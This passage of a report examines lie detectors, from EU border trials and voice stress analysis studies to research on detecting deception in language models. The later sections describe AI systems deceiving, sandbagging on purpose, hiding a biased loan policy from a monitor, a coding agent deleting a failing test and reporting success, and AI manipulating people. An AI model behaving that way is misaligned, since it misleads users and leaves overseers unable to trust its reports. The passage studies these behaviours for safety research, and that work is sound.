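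The question returned to the European Parliament in 2026. *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) reports that Commissioner Magnus Brunner denied that the Commission had funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors' for use in border checks". According to *EU project iBorderCtrl*, however, the TRESSPASS website had given the answer "Yes, in the general sense" to the question of whether the project was examining lie detectors.

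Brunner also said that EU-funded research had improved understanding of how reliable these technologies are. The two laboratory studies partly support this, because they show how far accuracy falls when a program is tested on people who were not in its training data. The border trials add little, because iBorderCtrl apparently did not evaluate its errors and TRESSPASS studied guards' opinions. Chiusi (2025), in *Automation on the Move*, found that the EU's research agency holds no documents on whether its border projects succeeded or failed.

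### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk when authorities use them for migration, asylum or border control, but does not ban them. The high-risk category also includes software that helps officials examine asylum applications, for instance by assessing the reliability of evidence. A system like ADDS would therefore be high-risk whether a border guard used it on a tourist or an asylum officer used it on an applicant.

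The Act covers these tools only in so far as other EU or national law allows authorities to use them, so classifying them as high-risk does not itself permit their use. An authority would still need a legal basis for the interview and for processing the data.

Under the 2024 text, the main duties for these high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original text also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make certain older systems comply.

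TNO suggests that the Act, and so these duties, might not apply to AI in border checks. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security, and TNO reasons that border checks partly serve that purpose. It adds that this might change once screening has shown that a traveller poses no security threat. The argument is weak for ordinary border checks, which also enforce immigration rules and so are not exclusively about national security. The Act also lists polygraphs in border control as high-risk, which would make little sense if all border control were exempt. The exemption would more plausibly cover an intelligence service that used a lie detector only to look for terrorists.

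Where the duties apply, developers must manage risks, use suitably representative data and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also state its accuracy in the instructions for the authorities that use it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. Developers and authorities register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. Travellers therefore could not find out how often a lie detector wrongly flags honest people as lying, even if border guards could.

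## Voice stress analysis tested against independent evidence

iBorderCtrl's border trials apparently produced no error rates. Lie detectors that analyse the voice have had a better field test, because researchers in Oklahoma found a setting where people had a reason to lie and a laboratory could check their answers. The speakers were newly arrested men, not travellers or asylum seekers. The researchers tested two commercial programs, one of which had more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies as users, according to its manufacturer.

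### From a lie to a tremor

Voice stress analysis assumes that lying causes stress and that stress changes the voice in a way software can detect. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) comes from the National Institute for Truth Verification, an American company. According to its manual, the muscles controlling the voice have a natural "micro-tremor", which stress suppresses. The software charts each short answer, and an operator reads a triangular shape as a sign of calm and a block-like shape as a sign of stress, and so possibly of lying.

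The makers of the other program, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), claim much more. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) reports that LVA supposedly applies 8,000 algorithms to 129 voice frequencies and can distinguish deception from excitement or confusion. The makers had not released the method for scientific review. The American distributor advertised a success rate of nearly 100% for expert users but presented no studies to support it.

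The Air Force Research Laboratory (2002) tested two systems whose vendors said only that they could detect stress, "possibly indicating deception". A program that detects stress well could still be poor at detecting lies. Suppose that 70% of liars and 50% of honest people are stressed during an interview, and that a program detects stress with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It will flag 62% of the liars and 50% of the honest people, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 56%. If liars and honest people are equally frightened, as asylum applicants may well be, the program will do no better than chance.

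### Urine tests as ground truth

Makers of these programs often dismiss laboratory tests because volunteers who lie on instruction have nothing to lose. Damphousse and colleagues therefore went to the Oklahoma County jail in February and March 2006. They randomly selected 356 men who had arrived within the previous 48 hours, and 319 of them completed an interview and gave a urine sample. The interviewers asked whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP (a hallucinogen) in the past 72 hours. A laboratory then tested the urine for these drugs.

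The interviewers used CVSA for the first 12 days and LVA for the next 12. They had taken each seller's week-long training course, and both sellers approved the questions in advance. Two months later, without knowing the urine results, the interviewers used the programs' output to decide which answers were marked as deceptive.

Nobody told these men to lie, so their lies were more natural than those in the suitcase experiment. The laboratory also tested everyone, whatever the programs indicated. But a urine test reveals only drug use, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. A man is unlikely to have forgotten taking cocaine in the past three days, so a denial followed by a positive test is probably a lie. Wrong answers about marijuana are harder to interpret because the question covered a whole month. Of the 51 answers about marijuana that the urine test contradicted, 34 came from men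 who said they had used it but tested negative. Most of them had probably misjudged when they last used it. Damphousse and colleagues repeated much of their analysis without these 34 men.

### A high score for missing every lie

On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the false answers and cleared 91.5% of the honest ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 53%, barely above chance.

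In the 15% figure, the five false answers about heroin count as much as the 51 about marijuana. Across all drugs, the programs flagged 17 of 138 false answers (12%) and 110 of 1,431 honest ones (8%). Only 13% of the flagged answers were false.

Damphousse and colleagues also report the share of answers that each program classified correctly, which looks far more impressive. CVSA was right about PCP for 92.2% of the men, but it caught none of the four who lied and flagged nine who were honest. It scored well because 163 of the 167 men were honest about PCP, and it cleared 154 of them. A program that never flagged anyone would have been right 97.6% of the time, so the 92.2% alone could mislead an agency deciding whether to buy CVSA.

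The next table counts people instead of answers. A man counts as a liar if the urine test contradicted any of his answers, and as flagged if the program marked any of his answers as deceptive. The table leaves out the 34 men who wrongly reported using marijuana.

| Program | Liars flagged | Honest men flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA | 14 of 40 (35.0%) | 38 of 108 (35.2%) | 49.9% |
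| LVA | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 14 of 95 (14.7%) | 56.4% |

CVSA flagged liars and honest men equally often. LVA did a little better, but the difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

Instructors for each program also did poorly when the researchers sent them the output, so inexperience does not explain the interviewers' poor results. The CVSA instructor considered about half of the charts unreadable or inconclusive. In the rest, he flagged 19% of the false answers and 27% of the honest ones. The LVA instructors caught only three of 68 false answers, and they too flagged honest answers more often than false ones. The instructors and interviewers often disagreed about the same recordings, so a suspect's result would depend partly on who read it.

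After the data collection, LVA's distributor objected that the interviewers had asked the questions too quickly and that the men had to answer in unnatural full sentences, although its own trainer had approved the plan beforehand and written, "It should work!" The distributor also argued that the men faced no real consequences for lying. This is a fairer criticism, since the researchers had promised the men that nothing in the interview could harm them. Damphousse and colleagues acknowledge that a police interview would put a suspect under more pressure. Still, nearly half of the cocaine users denied using it even though they knew a urine test would follow, so they evidently had some reason to lie.

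### Fewer lies with a machine in the room

The interviewers noticed that many men called the procedure a lie detector test and seemed unusually frank. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline" effect for people answering more honestly when they think a machine can reveal the truth. To check for this effect, Damphousse and colleagues compared their results with a 2003 survey in the same jail that asked about drug use without voice analysis. Both groups knew about the urine test. The table shows the share of drug users in each group who denied using drugs.

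| Drug found in urine | 2003, no voice analysis | 2006, voice analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Any drug (denied all use) | 40% | 14% |
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |

The fall from 40% to 14% is large, but the 2006 figure of 14% counts only drug users who denied all drug use. It leaves out, for example, a man who admitted smoking marijuana but falsely denied taking cocaine. In the table by person, 80 of 283 men gave at least one false answer. Denials fell by two-thirds for marijuana but hardly at all for cocaine, so the machine may mainly have led men to admit using the less serious drug.

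The researchers also did not randomly choose which men would face a machine. The two groups of men entered the jail more than two years apart. The earlier survey was longer, and its interviews took place in a hallway instead of a room. It is also unclear what the men in 2006 believed about the test. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) says that the researchers told them a program would detect deceptive answers. The full report says that the researchers described it as a test of stress and did not specifically mention deception, though most men seemed to guess that it was meant to detect deception.

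A cleaner experiment would randomly assign men to be interviewed with the real program, with a laptop that only appeared to analyse their voices, or with no machine. If the fake program produced as many admissions as the real one, any increase over the group with no machine would be due to the appearance of voice analysis rather than the analysis itself.

A worthless program could still earn a good reputation among the police. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 suspects at random, and detectives tell those 20 that the program detected lies. If five confess, the detectives will remember five successes and may assume that the other 15 are stubborn liars. They will probably never hear about the liars among the 80 suspects the program didn't flag. Asylum officers also lack feedback about the liars they miss.

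Deterrence is a benefit if it makes people more honest. But it can also lead to false confessions, because some suspects trust the machine more than their own memory. Damphousse and colleagues describe impressionable people who seem to have decided that they must have committed a crime and forgotten it. Deterrence may also fade as people learn that the machine does not work. Even if it lasts, it gives no reason to believe the program when it flags someone. If the program wrongly accuses an honest asylum seeker, its deterrent effect on other people does not help her.

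### Testing stress and lying separately

The jail study could not show which of the two assumptions had failed. CVSA might have correctly detected stress in men who were all stressed by their arrest. Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA*, tested the assumptions separately by recording people lying and telling the truth, both under stress and while calm.

The researchers recruited volunteers with strong opinions on subjects such as religion or gun control. For the stressful lies, the volunteers had to contradict these opinions convincingly while believing that their friends or peers would hear them. Some of these lies also came with the threat of an electric shock. For the stressful truths, the volunteers read statements they agreed with while expecting a shock. The researchers also recorded lies and truths told without pressure.

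The researchers measured the volunteers' pulse and skin response and asked how anxious they felt. They kept the 48 of 78 volunteers whose stress level more than doubled when they lied. This favoured CVSA, because it removed the calm liars whom a stress detector would miss.

Every statement contained a neutral sentence that could have been about anything. The researchers took the test samples from these sentences so that the operators could not judge from the words. The study was double-blind, and three teams read the charts without knowing which samples were lies. The first team was two University of Florida researchers with CVSA certificates, the second was three experienced operators supplied by the manufacturer, and the third was five phoneticians. The phoneticians did about as badly as the other two teams.

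| Samples | Flagged by the Florida team | Flagged by the manufacturer's team |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful lies | 64% | 65% |
| Stressful truths | 57% | 61% |
| Calm truths | 62% | 70% |

The manufacturer's team flagged 65% of stressful lies but also 70% of calm truths, so an advertisement that quoted only the first figure would be accurate but misleading. Both teams also flagged stressful truths less often than calm ones, so CVSA failed to detect even stress.

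The usual objection to laboratory tests is that nobody in them is as frightened as a suspect in a police station. Hollien and colleagues reply that too little stress would explain missed lies but not false alarms. If the program needed strong stress to react, it should have cleared almost all of the calm, truthful speakers.

A smaller test used 56 short answers from recordings of military trainees who faced punishment if their interrogators caught them lying. The trainees' heart rates typically rose to between 140 and 170 beats a minute when they lied. The three teams flagged between 19% and 38% of the lies and between 41% and 49% of the truthful answers. The sample was too small to support broad conclusions, but the higher stakes did not make the program accurate.

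The same group then tested LVA on a similar set of recordings. In *Stress and Deception in Speech*, Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009) found that LVA did not show the expected sensitivity to deception, truth or stress.

The voice may still contain some trace of lying. In the experiments described in *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, a program's built-in deception verdict was no better than chance, but some of the underlying voice measurements differed significantly between truthful and deceptive speech. These differences may be too small to judge one person by, and the researchers would need to test them on new speakers.

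### A critique and a legal threat

In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (2007), the Swedish phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda attacked the theory behind the programs. The Local (2009) reports that they reviewed about 50 years of research and found no scientific evidence that such lie detectors work.

*Charlatanry in Forensic Speech Science*, a set of Columbia University slides about the article, reports their objection that the original research on micro-tremors examined muscles in the arms, legs and fingers and never mentioned psychological stress. A later study looked for micro-tremors in the voice and found none. Hollien and colleagues add that, even if the small throat muscles did tremble, they move so quickly and in so many ways during speech that the tremor would probably not affect the sound.

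The phoneticians based their analysis of LVA on the public patent. Lacerda's later summary, *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*, calls the method a "rather crude and arbitrary voice analysis". A patent may not describe everything in the product on sale, so this criticism would be weaker on its own. But the jail study and the Florida tests used the actual software and found no convincing sign that it worked.

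Nemesysco, the Israeli company behind LVA, demanded that the publisher withdraw the article. The publisher removed it from the internet, leaving only an abstract. In a December 2008 note, the publisher said that the company and Amir Liberman, LVA's inventor, considered the article defamatory and inaccurate and complained that they had had no chance to comment. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009), the company also warned the two researchers that it might sue them for libel if they kept writing on the subject.

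The company was entitled to object to the word "charlatanry", which suggests dishonesty, not just error. But the withdrawal did not settle whether LVA works. Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Swedish researchers silenced by English law* (2010) reports that Lacerda told *The Times* he had expected the company to answer in the academic literature, not in court. The company could have given LVA to independent researchers to test on recordings of known lies and truths, and published the result. Instead, in March 2009, it issued a press release, which the blogger Neuroskeptic (2009) discussed in *Nemesysco Strike Back, in Press Release Form*.

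### The polygraph outside the laboratory

The polygraph has a stronger basis than voice stress analysis, because it measures real changes in breathing, heart rate and the skin. Damphousse and colleagues cite the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) for accuracy rates of 80% to 98% in studies since 1980. But the Council also identified major deficiencies in the technology in the same report, according to the National Institute of Justice.

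A polygraph that does well in a laboratory may do worse on suspects, who are frightened whether or not they are guilty. This gap is hard to measure because researchers who use real cases must first find out who lied, and they often ask the police. Damphousse and colleagues warn that the police may not know, since a court can convict a truthful suspect and a liar can escape conviction.

Relying on confessions to identify liars can make the polygraph look more accurate than it is. Suppose that examiners test 100 guilty suspects, all of whom deny the crime, and the polygraph flags 70. Detectives question these 70 harder, and 40 confess. They release the 30 who were not flagged. A researcher who counts only the suspects who confessed as proven liars will have 40 cases, all flagged by the polygraph, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 70%. The jail study avoided this problem because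 the urine test exposed the lies that the programs missed as well as the ones they caught.

The National Research Council advises security officials to compare the polygraph with other ways of detecting deception and deterring security violations, and to weigh the costs and benefits of each. Deterrence may be a legitimate reason to use a polygraph, but an agency that uses one for this reason should say so and not present deterrence as evidence that the test is accurate.

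### The Pentagon's polygraph programme

The US Department of Defense is trying to modernise the polygraph. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) vets people who hold or apply for security clearances. According to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), the Pentagon was preparing AI tools in July 2026 to estimate whether someone was trustworthy by analysing text, voices and faces.

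Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised these plans, and Sternstein asked the agency to respond. In a statement of 30 September, which she reported on 5 October, DCSA said that its current research did not include generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out analysing voices, brief facial expressions and facial movements that supposedly reveal emotions, but said it would "continue to monitor" these technologies in case they become useful.

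In its statement, DCSA did not say whether it had dropped the other AI models described in the slides, which would scan speech and writing for "deceptive speech" patterns. These models would analyse people's words instead of tremors in their voices, so the failure of CVSA and LVA does not prove that they would fail too. They would still need to be tested on people whose lies researchers could establish independently.

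DCSA has also funded research on eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that the research began as a test of whether changes in the eyes and pupils could reveal deception as reliably as a polygraph. Agreement between the two methods would not answer that question, because both could mistake the same nervous, honest person for a liar.

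The ordinary polygraph is still in use. In September 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* described tests on senior officers and civilian staff whom investigators suspected of talking to journalists. An innocent official who fails such a test has no independent evidence, such as a urine sample, to offer and may find it very hard to prove that the polygraph was wrong.

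## Deciding whether a language model has lied

In the Oklahoma jail, a urine test exposed false answers, and the researchers could reasonably assume that a man who had just taken cocaine knew it when he denied it. Researchers who test lie detectors on language models can often check the facts even more easily, for example that 7 × 6 is 42. But when a model gives a different answer, it is much less clear that the model believes the answer is false.

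Smith and colleagues base an argument about testing on this difficulty:

1. To find out whether a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. To label an example as strategic deception, they need to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.
3. With current language models, they often can't be sure of either.

If this is right, nobody can yet show that a detector works on strategic deception. A detector might work well, but a company would have little reason to delay a release because of an alarm nobody had validated.

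The need for labelled examples is hard to dispute, but critics can choose to detect something that is easier to label than strategic deception, or argue that researchers can establish a model's beliefs well enough.

### Reflex or strategy

Researchers could test whether the model that gives Alice wrong answers is acting on a reflex by telling it that Alice already knows the right answer. If it still gives her wrong answers, like the dog that whines at a sceptical owner, that would suggest a reflex.

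Smith and colleagues also discuss a harder case, a model that assessed loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another used the summary to make a decision. The trainers deliberately rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, so the monitor did not detect the bias. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

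Mixing the two kinds of behaviour can make test results meaningless. Suppose a test set contains 50 reflexes and 50 strategic deceptions, all labelled "deceptive". A detector that catches every strategic deception and no reflexes has a sensitivity of 50%. So does one that catches every reflex and no strategic deceptions, even though it would be useless against a scheming model.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple activation probes could catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probes worked because the models' internal states strongly reflected whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. Anthropic left open whether this would also be true of a model that became deceptive without such training.

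### Playing a part

Researchers have found it hard to get models to deceive anyone in their normal role as a helpful assistant, so they often invent situations that encourage deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, contains many such situations. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a security incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether there was a breach.

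When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that the facility was completely secure. MASK's rules would label this answer dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his eyes locked on the President's, as a thriller might. It may therefore have been writing a lie for a character, as a novelist does, without lying to the reader.

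Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller Google model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users.

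These answers make it risky to assume that a model playing the agent is trying to deceive anyone. They don't prove that the models recognized the scenarios as artificial at the time, because a question about plausibility may itself make a model notice this.

A model can also appear deceptive because it is following instructions. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help them make a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that wanted to trick the user would be unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was trying to refuse while also following the instruction to give a letter.

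### Prompts that change a belief

Researchers commonly label an answer a lie if it contradicts the model's answer in a neutral setting. This method works only if the model holds the same belief in both settings.

Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini, in the instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. When Gemini played MASK's characters, asking it to stop role-playing almost always restored its normal identity. The same request failed here, and Gemini gave up the claim only after long questioning with strong contrary evidence, or in response to contrived prompts. The request did work when the instructions told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instruction without "pretend" probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim was an honest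 error.

Their comparison with "pretend" is good evidence that Gemini was not merely obeying its instructions. It is weaker evidence against a lie, because a determined liar also sticks to a story under questioning. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that asking a model the same thing in several ways is a sensible way to find out what it believes only if it isn't lying.

### Whether a model believes anything

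Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs, arguing that a model only predicts which words will follow others and so "knows" facts only as an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words. For example, a program that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it has some record of how objects behave. Whether a given model works this way is a question for experiments. Goldstein and Levinstein have since defended the related view that language models represent the world.

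The experiments are difficult, however. People's actions often reveal their beliefs. Someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them to rise, even if they say otherwise. A chatbot mostly produces text, so if two of its statements conflict, there may be no action to show which one it believes.

Looking inside a model doesn't settle whether it has lied either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can forecast prices well by reversing his uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information that the model itself does not treat as true. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that an internal pattern counts as a belief only if it carries information about what is true, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

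A probe also learns to predict its training labels, which are not quite the same as the truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, so a probe could do well by detecting what most people believe or what appears in textbooks. It would then fail on a claim that the model represents as false but most people believe.

Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more practical view of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict its behaviour. But predicting behaviour from beliefs also requires some idea of what the system wants. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer something about its beliefs from how it behaves near an unattended plate. We are less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

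### Labelling falsehoods instead of deception

Because aims are hard to establish, many researchers ignore them and look for statements that a model believes to be false. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a false statement as a lie if the model "knew" the truth in some demonstrable sense. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise defines lie detection as judging whether a statement is a lie for a given model.

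The case for this approach is good when the facts are simple. Ren and colleagues check whether a model answers related questions consistently before they attribute a belief to it, and find that larger models pass these checks more often. They also cite evidence that a model which has learned a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, uses it reliably across prompts. If a model names the right city every time and then names another because a user offers it a reward, it seems reasonable to call that answer a lie. The consistency checks cannot show that the model still held the belief under the new prompt, but there is no obvious reason why the offer of a reward would change it.

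The labels quickly become unreliable as cases become less clear-cut. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated contradictions as possible lies. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. Some of the apparent lies were probably due to chance, because a model that guesses between two answers will contradict itself half the time even without pressure.

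GPT-5 can also make mistakes as a judge. A human reviewer checked at most ten cases of each type of lie and agreed with GPT-5 in 60% to 100% of them, depending on the type. Hopkins and colleagues write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

One test by Hopkins and colleagues shows how an explanation can be false without being a lie. They taught models, through examples, that a star marked the correct answer, and then put the star next to a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and gave other reasons for it. The researchers first treated this as lying, but they now think the model may not have access to the real cause of its choice. Canadian asylum claimants may likewise not know the real cause of a discrepancy that an adjudicator asks them to explain.

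von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with role-play by changing the definition of a lie. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an ordinary assistant, even if it was true to the character. They argue that a user who reads a falsehood can come to the same harm whatever the model's reason for producing it.

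This gives researchers clear labels that others can reproduce. But a detector that matched those labels perfectly would also flag a villain's false statements in a story. The next table shows how much the labels depend on the definition of lying. Its entries about beliefs and aims are judgments rather than measurements.

| Case | Contradicts the model's usual answer | Model believes it is false | Model aims to mislead |
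|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives Alice a wrong answer | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Model plays a flat-earther | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Gemini, told that it is Qwen, says so | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Model misleads with a true statement | No | No | Yes |

If these judgments are right, a detector that flagged everything except the misleading true statement would make no errors by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but would misclassify every case if it were meant to detect strategic deception.

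The lie detector approach does not cover statements that are true but misleading. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and checking those answers for lies, but this would help only if the model then said something false.

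Because a label covers only one claim, it can also miss an outright lie elsewhere in the answer. In a MASK scenario, a church's assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model said yes but made up reassuring details, such as that the animals never came near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest because the staff were aware of the rodents.

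The official answers used to judge whether a model has lied can be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a model check answers in a later version of the biological weapons test. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. It may have made mistakes too, but if an official answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer under pressure can be labelled as lying.

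### Reading the chain of thought

An answer is easiest to label as deceptive when the model has written out its intention to deceive. If a model's chain of thought contains a plan to hide a mistake from the user, and its answer then hides the mistake, few people would call the answer honest. Smith and colleagues accept labels made this way for current models, whose most sophisticated deceptions have relied on written reasoning.

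If researchers label every transcript without a written plan to deceive as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model did not write down. A detector that only reacted to phrases such as "I should conceal this" would then get a perfect score, while one that also caught unwritten deception would be marked down for false positives. Future models may be able to deceive without writing out a plan, or may reason in a code or in a form that isn't language.

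### Training a model to lie

Even with a model organism, it can be hard to tell whether the model has lied. Its makers know what they trained it to do, but they don't automatically know what it believes. A model that has learned to call the sky green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might be answering by reflex.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One family performs badly on tests unless it receives a password. Its makers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", that is, as underperforming on purpose. If such a model denies underperforming, its denial is false but may not be a lie.

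Researchers have built many of these organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta whose answers about itself are unreliable even before such training. Four of its answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training were false confessions, for example that it had a hidden objective.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own and looked for evidence of belief other than the lie itself. Some had learned that the user was a woman and had also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. In one test, a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery". The French sentence marks the speaker's gender, and the model chose the feminine form. Across such tasks, the organisms built on the newer of two base models acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time. The tasks could be completed without the belief, so even a model that held it firmly might not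 reach 100%.

This is much better evidence of lying than a bare denial, just as a man's claim to speak no French is more clearly a lie if he laughs at a French joke. Cooney and colleagues also kept only lies in which the model's chain of thought showed the hidden belief. But they warn that they had trained the models on written reasoning of this kind, so it may not reflect how the models produced their answers.

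Researchers can also try to make a model believe a false claim by training it on invented documents that treat the claim as fact. Smith and colleagues note that this sometimes works, but less well for implausible claims. Researchers therefore still have to check whether the model believes the claim.

### Proving a lie without a lie detector

To prove that a model organism is lying, its makers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests of lie detectors can therefore include only lies that some existing method can already expose.

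The method used to identify lies also favours detectors that rely on the same evidence. Suppose 100 models are lying and 60 of them reveal it in their chain of thought. If researchers test only on those 60, a detector that reads the chain of thought could catch every lie in the test but only 60% of the lies overall. Polygraph studies have the same flaw when they treat only suspects who confessed as proven liars. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a detector that read the chain of thought did best, and they attribute part of its success to the way they selected the lies.

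Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by establishing the model's belief with one kind of evidence, such as the French translation, and then testing a detector that sees only the model's denial. This is fair to detectors that rely on other evidence, but a model whose belief is evident in one way may also be easier to catch in others. Cooney and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

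### Lies that researchers did not design

Researchers could instead collect cases they did not create. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, which Casademunt and colleagues take as a sign that the models have knowledge they learned to suppress. These falsehoods are more realistic than a secret agent's, because the developers were not trying to test lie detectors. But an occasional correct answer shows only that the model contains the information, so the false answers might still be reflexes, like the answers to Alice.

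Models that act as well as talk should provide better evidence of whether they have lied. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test its program keeps failing, then reports that the program passed every test. The deletion contradicts the report, but a researcher would still have to rule out that the agent had lost track of what it had done.

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. That is harder to maintain after an August 2026 incident report by the AI Security Institute, which von Klinski and colleagues cite as an example of AI manipulating real people to advance its objectives.

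The remaining hope is that a detector developed on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues reported that a detector trained on one kind of instructed lie also worked on several others. Hopkins and colleagues found much weaker transfer between types of lie, but they could not tell how much of the weakness was due to the detectors, because the models may not have been lying in some of the cases. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, adds that most of the lies it used were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. An AI research assistant that deliberately overstated the strength of its evidence would be much harder to label. Smith and colleagues leave open whether detectors will generalise, but argue that finding out requires some real examples of strategic lies.

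### How good the labels need to be

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The more modest one is that a detector will help investigators find dangerous behaviour, alongside other tools. If a detector reliably reacts to models that sabotage their work, investigators can use it for this purpose even if it detects misbehaviour in general rather than tracking belief. They can also label sabotage without settling what the model believed.

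An ambitious aim of lie detection is to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". Current labels are far from accurate enough for this, because a flawless detector can look worse than one that repeats the labellers' mistakes.

Labelling errors matter less when researchers compare models than when they judge single answers. Smith and colleagues accept that MASK can still show which of two models is more inclined to lie, since the same errors are likely to affect both.

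### The volunteer with soap powder

Defenders of prompted lying can point out that psychologists have used instructed lies for decades. In the suitcase experiment behind iBorderCtrl, researchers told volunteers to give a false name and carry soap powder that stood for drugs. The volunteers were playing a part, just as the model does when it plays a secret agent, so it might seem that if role-play disqualifies the model's lies, it disqualifies theirs too.

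A volunteer who is given a card with a false name and asked to lie about who he is still knows his real name, so the researchers can be certain that he believes his answer is false. They cannot be certain of this with a language model, because the prompt that asks for the lie may also change what the model believes. The prompt may be almost the only information the model has about its situation.

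The volunteer also had the aim of convincing the interviewing avatar, even if the researchers gave it to him. A model that writes the secret agent's reply may be writing a scene for the person who wrote the prompt, who is not fooled and does not expect to be.

Both are doing what they were told, which makes them different from a real liar in an important way. A smuggler breaks the rules by lying, and so would a model that hid a goal from its developers. This difference could greatly affect what a detector learns. Von Klinski and colleagues found that almost all the existing probes they tested on one model tended to rate a wrong answer that followed a formatting instruction as more truthful than a right answer that broke it.

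In another respect, models are better subjects than people. Researchers can repeat an interview with a model thousands of times with one word changed, and it won't remember the earlier interviews as a human volunteer would. This let Smith and colleagues compare a Gemini that had been told it was Qwen with one that had been told to pretend to be Qwen.

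## Controlled tests of lie detectors on language models

Researchers usually test lie detectors on language models that they have instructed or trained to lie. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors in this way. All four did fairly well on models instructed to lie, but the three that rely on a model's internal states or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie.

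### How the four detectors work

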